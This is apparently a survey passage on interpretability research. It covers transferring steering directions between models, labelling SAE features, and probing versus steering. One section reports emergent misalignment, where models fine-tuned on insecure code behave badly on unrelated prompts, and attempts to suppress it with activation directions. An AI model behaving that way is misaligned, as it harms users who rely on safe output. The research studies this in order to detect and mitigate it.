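Murphy and Brostow obtained their vectors with the *Jacobian lens*, which Wes Gurnee and others introduced in 2026 in work on Claude models. For each word, the lens finds the direction at an intermediate layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and others interpreted these directions as a kind of shared workspace.

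A *Jacobian* is a table that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the activation at layer ℓ and position p in the text, and the outputs are the final activations at that position and every later one, p′. The lens adds up the effects on those positions and averages over many texts and starting positions:

J = average of Σ ∂(final activation at p′) / ∂(activation at layer ℓ and position p)

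The vector for a word t is then

v = Jᵀu

where u is the readout that gives the word's score.

For example, suppose J has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and the readout for "dog" is u = (3, −1). Then v = (3, 5). If the second neuron's activation rises by 0.1, the final activation changes by (0.2, 0.1), so the score for "dog" changes by 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Using v gives the same answer, 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

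A probe finds a direction from the inputs that produce it, whereas the Jacobian lens uses the direction's effect on the output. In 18 of the 19 language models that Murphy and Brostow checked, adding a word's vector halfway through the network made that word the top candidate for at least 92 per cent of words. The method could have failed here, because the lens's formula averages over texts and is exact only for tiny changes, and steering uses much larger ones.

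### Carrying words between language models

Murphy and Brostow first asked whether different models arrange these vectors in the same way. They used 23 language models from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3), with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they tabulated the cosines between the vectors for 1,456 words, then compared the tables using a version of CKA that corrects for the inflated scores Gröger and colleagues found in wide models.

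| What they compared across families | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Vectors at the first layer | 0.50 |
| Vectors at 87 per cent of the network's depth | 0.78 |
| Readouts alone, without the Jacobian | 0.64 |
| Vectors from networks with trained readouts but random layers | 0.57 |
| Vectors with the word labels shuffled | 0.002 |

A good part of the similarity therefore comes from the readouts, and the trained layers add to it. When Murphy and Brostow removed the part predictable from simple word co-occurrence statistics, the late-layer similarity fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. This rules out the simplest explanation based on shared training data, but models trained on similar web pages could still share more complicated patterns.

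They then tested steering in 56 source–receiver pairs, using a rotation fitted on 6,000 words, with 300 other words held out. In late layers, the translated vector multiplied the probability of the intended word by about 40 million on average, slightly more than the receiver's own vector did. The steering vectors were large, roughly as long as the distance from a typical activation to the average activation.

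The side effects on other words are a more demanding test. A push towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburettor". Murphy and Brostow measured how the translated vector changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words, corrected for words whose probabilities tend to rise under any push, and compared the result with the effect of the receiver's own vector.

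| Alignment map | Correlation of side effects, middle layers | Correlation of side effects, late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Shuffled rotation | 0 or below | 0 or below |

Murphy and Brostow say the rotation recovers 92 per cent of the steering achieved by an unconstrained linear map. This figure is a ratio of correlations (0.78 for the rotation against 0.85 for the linear map, or 0.72 against 0.78), so it doesn't compare how strongly the two maps steer. When they rescaled each model's axes according to how much its own vectors varied along them, the rotation's correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.77. This closed most of the gap, so a shear between the two spaces adds very little.

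### Turning a dog into an elephant

The most striking demonstration carries a direction from a model that has only read text into one that looks at pictures. The receiver, Qwen3-VL-2B, divides a photograph into small patches, computes an activation for each and answers questions about the picture. Murphy and Brostow proceeded as follows:

1. They computed vectors for 1,446 words in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model.
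2. They computed vectors for the same words in Qwen3-VL's image patches, by tracing the model's answers back to the patches with the Jacobian lens.
3. They fitted a rotation between the two sets. The objects used for testing, including dogs and elephants, were not among the 1,446 words.
4. They subtracted Llama's "dog" vector from its "elephant" vector and rotated the difference into Qwen3-VL's space.
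5. They added the result to every patch of a photograph of a dog, with a length of about 8 per cent of a typical patch activation.

When asked what was in the photograph, Qwen3-VL answered "elephant" instead of "dog". Across 24 pairs of objects and four source models, the same procedure made it name the new object in 87 per cent of tests, compared with 99 per cent when using Qwen3-VL's own vectors.

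In another version, the researchers put two photographs of dogs side by side and changed only the patches in one half. Qwen3-VL's output placed the new object in that half alone in 92 per cent of tests, compared with 90 per cent when that half held a real photograph of the new object. With a shuffled rotation, it never did.

To test whether the vector only makes the model say the word "elephant", Murphy and Brostow asked ten questions that did not name the object, such as whether it had wheels or could fly. When the right answers for the old and new objects differed, the steered model gave the new object's answer 74 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent without steering. But the vector also made Qwen3-VL name the new object in 26 per cent of tests on a plain grey image, so part of the effect does not seem to depend on what is in the picture.

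Much of the information the rotation carries is also available in simpler sources. GloVe vectors, which have 300 dimensions and record only which words tend to occur together in text, made Qwen3-VL name the new object in 51 per cent of tests. A rotation of Llama-style vectors limited to 300 dimensions did so in 74 per cent.

### Image classifiers that never saw text

Qwen3-VL learned from images paired with text, which could explain why its space lines up with a language model's. Murphy and Brostow therefore used 19 image classifiers trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories. The classifiers never received the category names, which the researchers used to pair each classifier's vectors with a language model's. The researchers fitted each rotation on almost 600 categories and tested it on 120 others, excluding close relatives of the test categories from the fitting.

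The table shows how well the translated vectors worked in different receivers, including the text-to-image model SDXL. The scores for the classifiers and the steered language models are increases in log odds relative to the alternatives.

| Receiver and measure | Rotation | Best linear map | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL names the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| SDXL draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
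| Image classifier, steered from a language model | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| Language model, steered from an image classifier | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

Transfer worked in both directions in all 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model, while shuffled rotations had almost no effect. The increase of 3.1 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 20, but it is only 20 to 23 per cent of what the receiver's own vector achieves. Closely related categories rose by about two thirds as much as the intended one. The intended category gained more than all of its relatives in 47 per cent of tests, compared with 29 per cent expected by chance. Transfer therefore mostly conveys the general kind of object, which fits the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues found between vision and language models.

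Even in these classifiers, humans may have influenced the shared structure. The classifiers' 1,000 categories come from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning, so the training labels reflect distinctions that English speakers make.

Transfer between classifiers that both process video was more precise. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on 318 human actions, such as playing the guitar, then tested 80 others on networks from six families, including one built entirely from convolutions, a very different design from a transformer. A second set of tests used actions that a network can recognise only from the order of the frames. Average success rates ranged from 48 to 68 per cent of clips across groups of models, compared with at most 0.2 per cent for shuffled rotations.

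Murphy and Brostow list several limits. Their main tests between language models use base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and single-token words. The lens also ignores nonlinear effects and differences between texts. The agreement appears to require a network trained end to end to produce a meaningful output, such as words or object categories. They attached a simple classifier to image networks trained without labels and compared the networks' Jacobian lens vectors with those of language models. The agreement was weaker than for the same networks with random layers.

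### Carrying a labelled dictionary

Naming an SAE's features takes a lot of work, and researchers normally have to repeat it for every model. *Atlas-Alignment* proposes a way to reuse the labels. Its "atlas" is a dictionary of about 16,000 labelled SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. To connect another model to it, the researchers run the same 500,000 short texts through both models, record how strongly each text activates each atlas feature and each neuron in the new model, and fit a map between the two sets of activations. They can then pick a label such as "Chess-related terminology and figures" and find the closest match in the new model. In one version of Llama, the best match for that label was a neuron that responded to commentary on chess games.

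They tested whether the labels still applied on another 500,000 texts. For 100 atlas features, they used the translated direction to rank the texts in the new model. When one text had activated the original feature and another had not, the direction translated by the rotation ranked the activating text higher about 80 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and layer.

In a second test, the researchers took 454 Llama neurons with reliable descriptions, generated texts to match each description, and used the atlas to identify which neuron the texts belonged to. The score is 1 if the right neuron always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. The rotation scored 0.97, compared with 0.015 for chance. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.85 when fitted on 10,000 texts but only 0.03 when fitted on all 500,000. A less restricted map can therefore be much worse at preserving the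 identity of individual features, at least with this fitting method.

The translated directions also steered the models' output. For each of ten concepts, the researchers steered each model while it continued 32 opening phrases, and another language model judged whether the concept appeared. A score of 100 means that the concept appeared in every continuation, and 0 means that steering made no difference. At the best steering strength tried, directions translated with the rotation scored about 24 in GPT-2 and Qwen 3B, 27 to 55 in single layers of Llama, and 85 in five layers of Llama steered together. Random directions scored between 1 and 8.

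These tests show less about new concepts than Murphy and Brostow's do. The evaluation texts were new, but the texts used to fit the map were a broad sample that must have included chess, cats and most other common subjects. The map could therefore have learned where those concepts lie in both models, even though nobody had labelled them.

### Matching many layers to many

Every transfer experiment also has to decide which layers to compare. The simplest rule uses relative depth, so that layer 8 of a 16-layer model corresponds to layer 16 of a 32-layer one. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let the data decide instead. Their method, MATCHA, rebuilds each layer of the target model in two stages:

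1. It takes a weighted average of all the source model's layers. For example, target layer 10 might be 20 per cent source layer 13, 50 per cent layer 14 and 30 per cent layer 15. A small network chooses the weights separately for each input.
2. It passes the average through a function that converts source activations into target activations. This function is the same for every layer.

Sudakov and colleagues fitted the method to 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On new prompts, they checked whether the rebuilt activation was closer to the target model's activation for that prompt than to its activation for any other prompt. It was in 81 to 85 per cent of cases, compared with 69 to 76 per cent for a version that matched layers by relative depth.

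The weights mostly match early layers with early layers and late layers with late layers, but each target layer draws on several neighbouring source layers. Restricting the method to one source layer made the results worse, as did using the same weights for every input. A description such as "the state at layer 14" may therefore have no exact counterpart at any single layer of another model.

To test a practical use, Sudakov and colleagues trained a probe on the target model to detect hallucinated answers to trivia questions, then applied it to activations carried over from the source model. The table gives the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would give 0.5.

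| Alignment method | Models of similar size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Relative depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Optimal transport | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.652 |

The scores are modest, and the results for optimal transport, an older method for matching layers and features, make them hard to interpret. Activations rebuilt by optimal transport were closest to the right prompt in only 3 to 4 per cent of cases, but its probe scores almost matched those of the relative-depth method. The probe evidently needs very little of the detail in an activation. It might, for instance, respond only to how obscure a question is, which would predict errors in almost any model without showing how a particular model arrived at its answer.

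### Directions for emergent misalignment

Objects and words are relatively easy to translate between models because their meanings are clear. Broad patterns of behaviour are harder, but there is some sign that they carry over too. Murphy and Brostow translated the directions for seven character traits between models trained to follow instructions, using a rotation fitted only on words. For every trait they could test, the translated direction shifted the receiving model's behaviour the same way as that model's own direction, with 57 per cent of the effect on average.

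In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models (a Qwen, a Gemma, a Llama and a Ministral) on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Syed measured misalignment by *code spillover*, the number of replies to 115 test prompts that contained code or references to insecure coding. Spillover rose from 4 replies before fine-tuning to between 43 and 76 afterwards. It is easy to count but is a narrow stand-in for deception or other harmful behaviour.

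For each model, Syed subtracted the average activation before fine-tuning from the average after it. Removing the resulting direction from the fine-tuned model's activations reduced code spillover by 21 to 51 replies. Syed repeated the test with three substitutes of the same length: a random direction, a direction at right angles to the real one, and the real direction from the wrong layer. The real direction passed a control if the substitute reduced spillover by less than half as much. The Qwen, Llama and Ministral directions passed all three controls. Gemma's direction failed the random control on the default seed but passed it on three other seeds.

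Syed next used a linear map to translate the directions between models. Six of the twelve possible transfers substantially reduced spillover. The third control for these six used the wrong source or layer.

| Transfer | Spillover before and after | Controls passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma to Qwen | 70 to 27 | Right-angled direction only |
| Qwen to Llama | 79 to 33 | None |
| Gemma to Llama | 79 to 56 | None |
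| Qwen to Ministral | 55 to 30 | Wrong source or layer only |
| Gemma to Ministral | 55 to 35 | None |
| Ministral to Llama | 82 to 69 | None |

None of the six transferred directions passed every control. Syed writes that they all failed all the tests, which slightly overstates it, because two passed one control each. All six failed the comparison with a random direction, so these results don't show that the translated directions suppressed the behaviour because of what they represent.

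Without the controls, the drop from 79 to 33 would have looked like strong evidence of a shared misalignment direction. The elephant experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because a random perturbation can easily stop a model from doing something but will rarely make it name one particular animal.

Syed describes Gemma and Qwen as good donors of directions and Llama as a poor one. The length of the translated vectors may be a simpler explanation for this pattern. Syed subtracted each vector at whatever length the map gave it, so the change was larger for pairs of models with longer translated vectors. Random vectors of the same length worked about as well, as we would expect if the size of the change is what matters.

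The failure may be due to a poor map, so it does not show that the four models lack a shared direction. Syed fitted the map on activations for only 115 prompts, in spaces with more than a thousand dimensions, and used the same prompts to find the directions and test the steering. Murphy and Brostow used 6,000 words for their maps between language models. Some of Syed's translated directions distinguished fine-tuned activations from original ones fairly well, with 90 per cent accuracy when translated from Gemma to Ministral, so a direction can work for detection without giving specific control.

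### What a successful transfer shows

A successful transfer shows that a map between the models exists and that it preserves a function. For example, the map turns Llama's vector for raising "elephant" into a vector that raises "elephant" in the receiver. The two states need not be identical or have the same overall effects. Murphy and Brostow steered language models from different families, each with its own vector for the same word, and found that the side effects on other words had a correlation of only about 0.44 to 0.51. The shared label "the direction for 'dog'" therefore determines the main effect on the output much better than it determines the side effects.

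However, the success of a rotation offers a way to describe a direction without using one network's coordinates. A rotation fitted in this way translates a vector using only the lengths of the source's word vectors and the angles between them. We could therefore discard Llama's coordinates and describe its "elephant" direction by its angles with the directions for "zoo", "lorry" and thousands of other words. This relational description is much more detailed than a label. In the middle layers of language models, it picked out a direction that made the intended word the top candidate 95.5 per cent of the time, compared with 98.2 per cent for the receiver's own vector. In image classifiers, the same kind of description mostly identified the right neighbourhood of categories.

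It is still unclear why the angles agree, since normalisation fixes them only within each network. Murphy and Brostow suggest that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis may explain this, but leave testing it to future work.

Steering also doesn't show how often a model enters the corresponding state by itself. A receiver may respond correctly to an "elephant" vector that researchers add, yet rarely use that direction when it reads about elephants. Murphy and Brostow have some indirect evidence about this. When they gave more weight to the directions along which activations vary most in ordinary text, the similarity between language models rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The models are therefore most similar along those directions, but this is an average over many words and may not hold for any particular one.

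## Whether a feature's description fixes behaviour

A transfer experiment tests a direction by its effect on the output. Researchers name most features in language models after the inputs that activate them, however, and such a name can be accurate without determining what the feature makes the model do.

### From activating inputs to a label

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, an early method for labelling neurons in vision networks automatically. MILAN collects the 15 images that activate a neuron most, marks the regions that the neuron responds to, and looks for the description d with the highest value of

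log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

where E is the set of marked regions, p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe those regions as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron at all. The second term counts against vague descriptions. A neuron that responds to grass near animals should get that label and not "outdoor scenes", which would suit many other neurons. Both probabilities come from models trained on about 60,000 human descriptions. The researchers acknowledged that the regions do not completely characterise what a neuron does in the wider network.

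In 2023, Steven Bills and others used GPT-4 to label GPT-2's neurons based on text that activated them, and their procedure became standard for SAE features. One language model, the explainer, reads activating text and writes a label. Another, the scorer, uses the label to predict how the feature responds to new text. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) examine four ways to score a label.

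| Score | What the scorer does | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the feature's activation on every token | Correlation between predicted and actual activations |
| Detection | Picks out the passages that activate the feature | How well it separates them from other passages |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens are ones that activate the feature | How well it separates correct marks from wrong ones |
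| Purity | Grades how well passages fit the label | Whether the passages that fit have the highest activations |

Researchers changed one step of the procedure at a time for about 250 features in each of two models, and measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. This share is 1 if every feature keeps its score and about 0 if the scores are reshuffled at random. Rewording the labels made little difference to simulation scores, with shares of 0.86 and 0.93 in the two models. Drawing a new sample of activating passages from the same collection of text reduced the share to about zero. For detection scores, the share was only slightly higher, at 0.18 and 0.07. For three of the four scores, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random lists would.

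The average score over all features stayed fairly stable, so reporting only averages would hide the problem. The labels could still be right, because the share would also be low if the features were all about equally easy to label. But a researcher who picks the best-scoring features for a steering experiment may be picking nearly at random.

### What the label leaves out

Even a label with perfect scores describes only when a feature is active. Suppose models A and B each have a feature that responds to medical questions, and both features have an activation of 2 on a question about chest pain. Each model multiplies this activation by its own weight and adds the result to the logit for "recommend a doctor".

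| | Activation | Weight on "recommend a doctor" | Shift in the logit | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | +1.5 | +3 | Multiplies them by about 20 |
| Model B | 2 | −0.5 | −1 | Divides them by about 2.7 |

An explainer would write "medical question" for both features. To predict the shift, the description must also include the feature's effect on the output. Neither the activation nor the weight is enough on its own, because we could double the activation in model A and halve the weight, which would keep their product at +3 and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

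In a real model, many layers usually lie between the feature and the output, so researchers have to measure the feature's effect by changing it and running the rest of the model. The effect may depend on the text. Predicting the model's output also requires knowing what everything else contributes. If the rest of model A adds −5 to the logit and the rest of model B adds +5, the totals are −2 and +4. Model B is then more likely to recommend a doctor, even though its medical feature makes that recommendation less likely.

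### Describing features by their effects

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that a feature's description should cover both what activates the feature and how the feature affects the model's output. One of their example features is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. These two facts suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" only when taken together.

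They compared three methods that give an explainer different evidence:

- **MaxAct** uses the texts that activate the feature most.
- **VocabProj** uses the tokens whose readouts align most and least with the feature's direction.
- **TokenChange** uses the tokens whose logits change most when researchers amplify the feature.

The researchers then tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five produced more activation on average. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote text, then did the same with two random features. A judge chose which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The researchers set the amplification so that every feature changed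 the model's next-token predictions by the same amount.

Across about 12,000 features from four models, MaxAct usually did better than VocabProj and TokenChange on the input test and worse on the output test, by up to 15 to 30 per cent. Descriptions that combined all three kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests. But on the output test, even the best descriptions led the judge to the right texts only about 66 per cent of the time for features in the residual stream, and 45 to 50 per cent for those in feedforward layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues admit that the output test is noisy, and VocabProj and TokenChange can describe only effects that can be expressed in tokens.

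They also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma 2 features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests.

| How the two descriptions relate | Share of features |
|---|---|
| They are similar | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output description is more general | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

A label taken from inputs is often a fair guide to a feature's effects, but researchers cannot rely on it without checking. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite two earlier results that support this caution. Jing Huang and others found in 2023 that neurons labelled by the method of Bills and others lacked causal influence on the concepts in their labels. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo and others found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and a score based on interventions.

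Input-based labels also depend on which texts researchers use. Up to 29 per cent of the features in some Gemma 2 SAEs are "dead", meaning that none of the texts activate them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on the tokens that these features promote or suppress, and the prompts activated 62 per cent of the dead residual-stream features they tested and 9 per cent of those in feedforward layers. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and one token, so the features may still play little part in ordinary text.

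### Choosing features that steer

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure the distinction with two scores. Both use a list of the 20 tokens whose readouts align best with the feature's direction. The *input score* is the fraction of the feature's most activating tokens that are on the list. The *output score* measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of a listed token after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

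Among 6,800 features from two sizes of Gemma 2, few had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were most common in the first half of the network, and high output scores in the last third. For example, a feature for the word "primary" in layer 8 of Gemma 2 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately did nothing useful, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

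When Arad and colleagues steered with features chosen at random, the continuations contained 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens on average, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 when they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9. This comparison is partly circular, since the output score measures whether the feature promotes the tokens that the test counts. Their second test, on the steering benchmark AxBench, is more independent because it uses a language model to score whether the text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions.

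| Method, tested on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, in Arad and colleagues' rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but much of this comes from the difference between AxBench's figures and their rerun. Compared with the rerun, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other. The filter may also have removed some of the harder concepts, because AxBench pairs each concept with a feature, and discarding the feature also discards the concept. Still, the features already had labels that matched the concepts, and the filter selected among them using only their effects. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated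 Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that choosing the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

### The best probe is not the best steering direction

An SAE feature might steer badly because the SAE found the wrong direction. But even when researchers know the concept in advance and can choose any direction for it, the best direction for detecting the concept may differ from the best one for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tests this with a continuous family of directions.

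At one end of the family is the mean difference Δμ, the average activation for texts that have the property minus the average for texts that lack it. The other end also takes account of how much activations vary among texts of the same class. The formula is

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, rescaled to length 1

where Σ contains the variances and covariances within the classes and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions along which texts of the same class vary a lot. As λ grows, this adjustment fades and the result approaches Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in multiples of τ, the average variance per dimension.

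Suppose a layer has two neurons and the mean difference between positive and negative reviews is (3, 1). Within each class, the neurons vary independently, with variances of 9 and 1, so τ is 5.

| λ | Direction, before rescaling | Gap between the classes, in standard deviations | Cosine with the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.33, 1) | 1.41 | 0.60 |
| τ | (1.29, 1) | 1.22 | 0.94 |
| Very large | (3, 1) | 1.10 | 1.00 |

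Each neuron separates the classes by one standard deviation, so the best probe relies on both equally. It gives the first neuron a third of the second neuron's weight only because the first neuron's values are three times as spread out. But most of the difference between the class means lies along the first neuron, and a push along the best probe mainly changes the second. If the model's output depends on movement along the difference between the means, pushing along the best probe will steer the model weakly.

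The experiments tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, the probe had to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and steering had to raise the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, the probe read Yelp reviews, and steering had to make positive words more likely than negative ones after "Overall, the experience was".

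A direction could look better simply because the researchers steered more strongly along it. Sadeghi and Becker therefore set the steering strength for each direction so that all directions had the same small side effect on 200 neutral sentences. They measured this side effect as the average KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering. This equalises disruption on neutral text, though not necessarily on the task itself.

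In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best with λ near τ, or at most 3τ. The best probes gave a text with the property a higher score than one without it 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's steering effect.

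To check other layers, Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They treated directions within one standard error of the best as tied. In 59 of the 60 cases, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions did, and in 55 of those the two sets did not overlap. Tigges and colleagues had seen a similar gap in Pythia between a probe's sentiment direction and one trained on the effects of swaps.

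The exact location of the best steering direction is less certain. For sentiment, an intermediate direction at first steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the mean difference. When the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31 per cent in Qwen. The separation between probing and steering remained in all six combinations. It also remained when the researchers rotated the activation towards the direction instead of adding the direction to it, in the four combinations where rotation could use the full budget.

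### Detection transfers better than control

The distinction between detecting and changing a concept also matters when researchers transfer probes and steering directions between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between each pair of models on neutral text, without concept labels. A steering direction is a change in activation, so the map from the source model to the target model can be applied to it directly. A probe scores activations, so it needs the reverse map to convert the target's activations into the source's space first.

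| Concepts | Transfers | Performance that translated probes kept | Steering effect that translated mean differences kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and sentiment | 12 | 81–91% | 44–93% |
| "Unknown" (the model has no correct answer) | 6 | 89–96% | 30–79% |

The figures for probes count only performance above chance. In 11 of the 12 transfers for truthfulness and sentiment, the mean difference kept a smaller share of its effect than the probe kept of its performance.

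This evidence is weaker than it looks from the count. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to call a share of at least 80 per cent strong and a share below 50 per cent weak, and by those criteria nine of the 12 transfers were inconclusive. The 12 transfers also involve only three models, so one unusual model would affect many of them. Probe performance was close to its ceiling, which makes losses look small. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes kept 65 to 79 per cent and beat the mean difference in nine of 12 cases. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, so part of the loss in steering may come from the maps. Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations to word vectors, and these carried steering effects between language models with much less loss, though for single words rather than broad properties.

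A direction's geometry can be a poor predictor of its effect. The "unknown" direction translated from Qwen to Gemma pointed partly away from Gemma's own, with a cosine of −0.36. It still made Gemma decline to answer 7 percentage points more often on questions where Gemma had been wrong and unsure, while a random direction raised the rate by 1 point.

The "unknown" experiments also show that the effect of one direction depends on the rest of the model's state. Each model answered 4,000 trivia questions six times and was allowed to reply "I don't know". Sadeghi and Becker looked at questions where all six attempts failed and the model's main answer was wrong. They called the error confident if at least four of the five other attempts repeated that answer, and uncertain if at most two did. They then pushed every question along the same direction within the same budget.

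| Rise in "I don't know" answers, in percentage points | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |

The label "pushed towards 'unknown'" fits both kinds of error equally well, but the behaviour that follows is very different in each case. To predict that behaviour, we would also need to know how strongly the model favoured its original answer.

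### Labels from networks that have learned nothing

If a feature's label reflects something a network has learned, the labelling procedure should fail on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained network and its random copies overlapped.

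Random networks can produce interpretable features because their inputs already have structure. The word "Paris" enters the network as the same list of numbers every time, and because the random weights are fixed, they process it the same way apart from the influence of its context. A feature that responds to "Paris" can therefore exist without any learning. Heap and colleagues tested this with a control in which every occurrence of a word entered as new random numbers, and the scores fell almost to chance. They leave open whether random layers only preserve the structure of the input or also add to it.

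In the random copies, most features at every depth responded to only one or a few words, while in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

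Later studies only partly support this result. Gerasimov and colleagues also obtained high detection scores from a GPT-2 with random weights, although its SAE features did not reappear across seeds. *SAEBench* (2025) repeated the comparison on a Pythia model with a billion parameters. The trained model's labels scored only slightly higher than the random model's, but its SAE did much better on most tests that use known concepts, such as classifying texts with a few features. The random model did better on one test, which measures whether removing a concept's features disrupts only the probe for that concept.

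*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for concepts in a model's individual dimensions instead of using an SAE, and found almost none in random networks. Of 175 concepts, none passed the paper's threshold in randomised versions of Qwen and Gemma, and 11 passed in a randomised Mistral. An unsupervised search found only one feature, and it responded to "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding", which have no evident connection. Whether random networks yield plausible labels therefore depends on the method and the score.

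A related control randomises the SAE rather than the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts either fixed at random values or allowed to move only slightly from them.

| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of automatic labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classifying texts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
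| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most troubling for the output-based approach because it comes from an intervention. A direction that reliably changes a fact is a way to change that fact, even if researchers chose the direction at random. But the effect does not show that the network itself uses that direction as a unit.

Training also shaped the partly random SAEs more than their name suggests. In one kind, it could turn each direction by up to 37 degrees. Where the directions were fixed, it could still adjust when each feature became active. The result therefore shows that these measures are insensitive, but it does not establish how much a fully trained SAE has learned.

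### Controls for each kind of claim

The controls that a label must pass depend on what researchers use it to claim. For the medical feature, they would be as follows.

| Claim | Control |
|---|---|
| It responds to medical questions | The label predicts activations on new texts, over several samples and more than one collection |
| The network learned it | The same procedure does clearly worse on a copy with random weights |
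| It is more than a product of one SAE | It reappears with other seeds and outperforms a partly random SAE |
| It makes the model recommend a doctor | Raising and lowering it changes the recommendation more than random directions with the same side effects do |
| It does so in other models | The effect recurs in models that the researchers did not use to write the label |

The controls are useful only if the score can detect a failure. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs for an image model with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Only some of the scores it tested ranked the trained SAEs clearly above both, and one score was highest for the untrained SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses artificial data with known features and includes an SAE that recovers them exactly. A benchmark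 that doesn't rank this SAE first is measuring something other than how well SAEs recover the features.

Models A and B would both pass the first control, and perhaps the second and third. In the fourth, raising the feature would make model A more likely to recommend a doctor and model B less likely. A shared description that predicts the effect would therefore have to include the effect's direction and size, since "medical question" would cover only the inputs.

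## Whether a description fixes belief, deception or emotion

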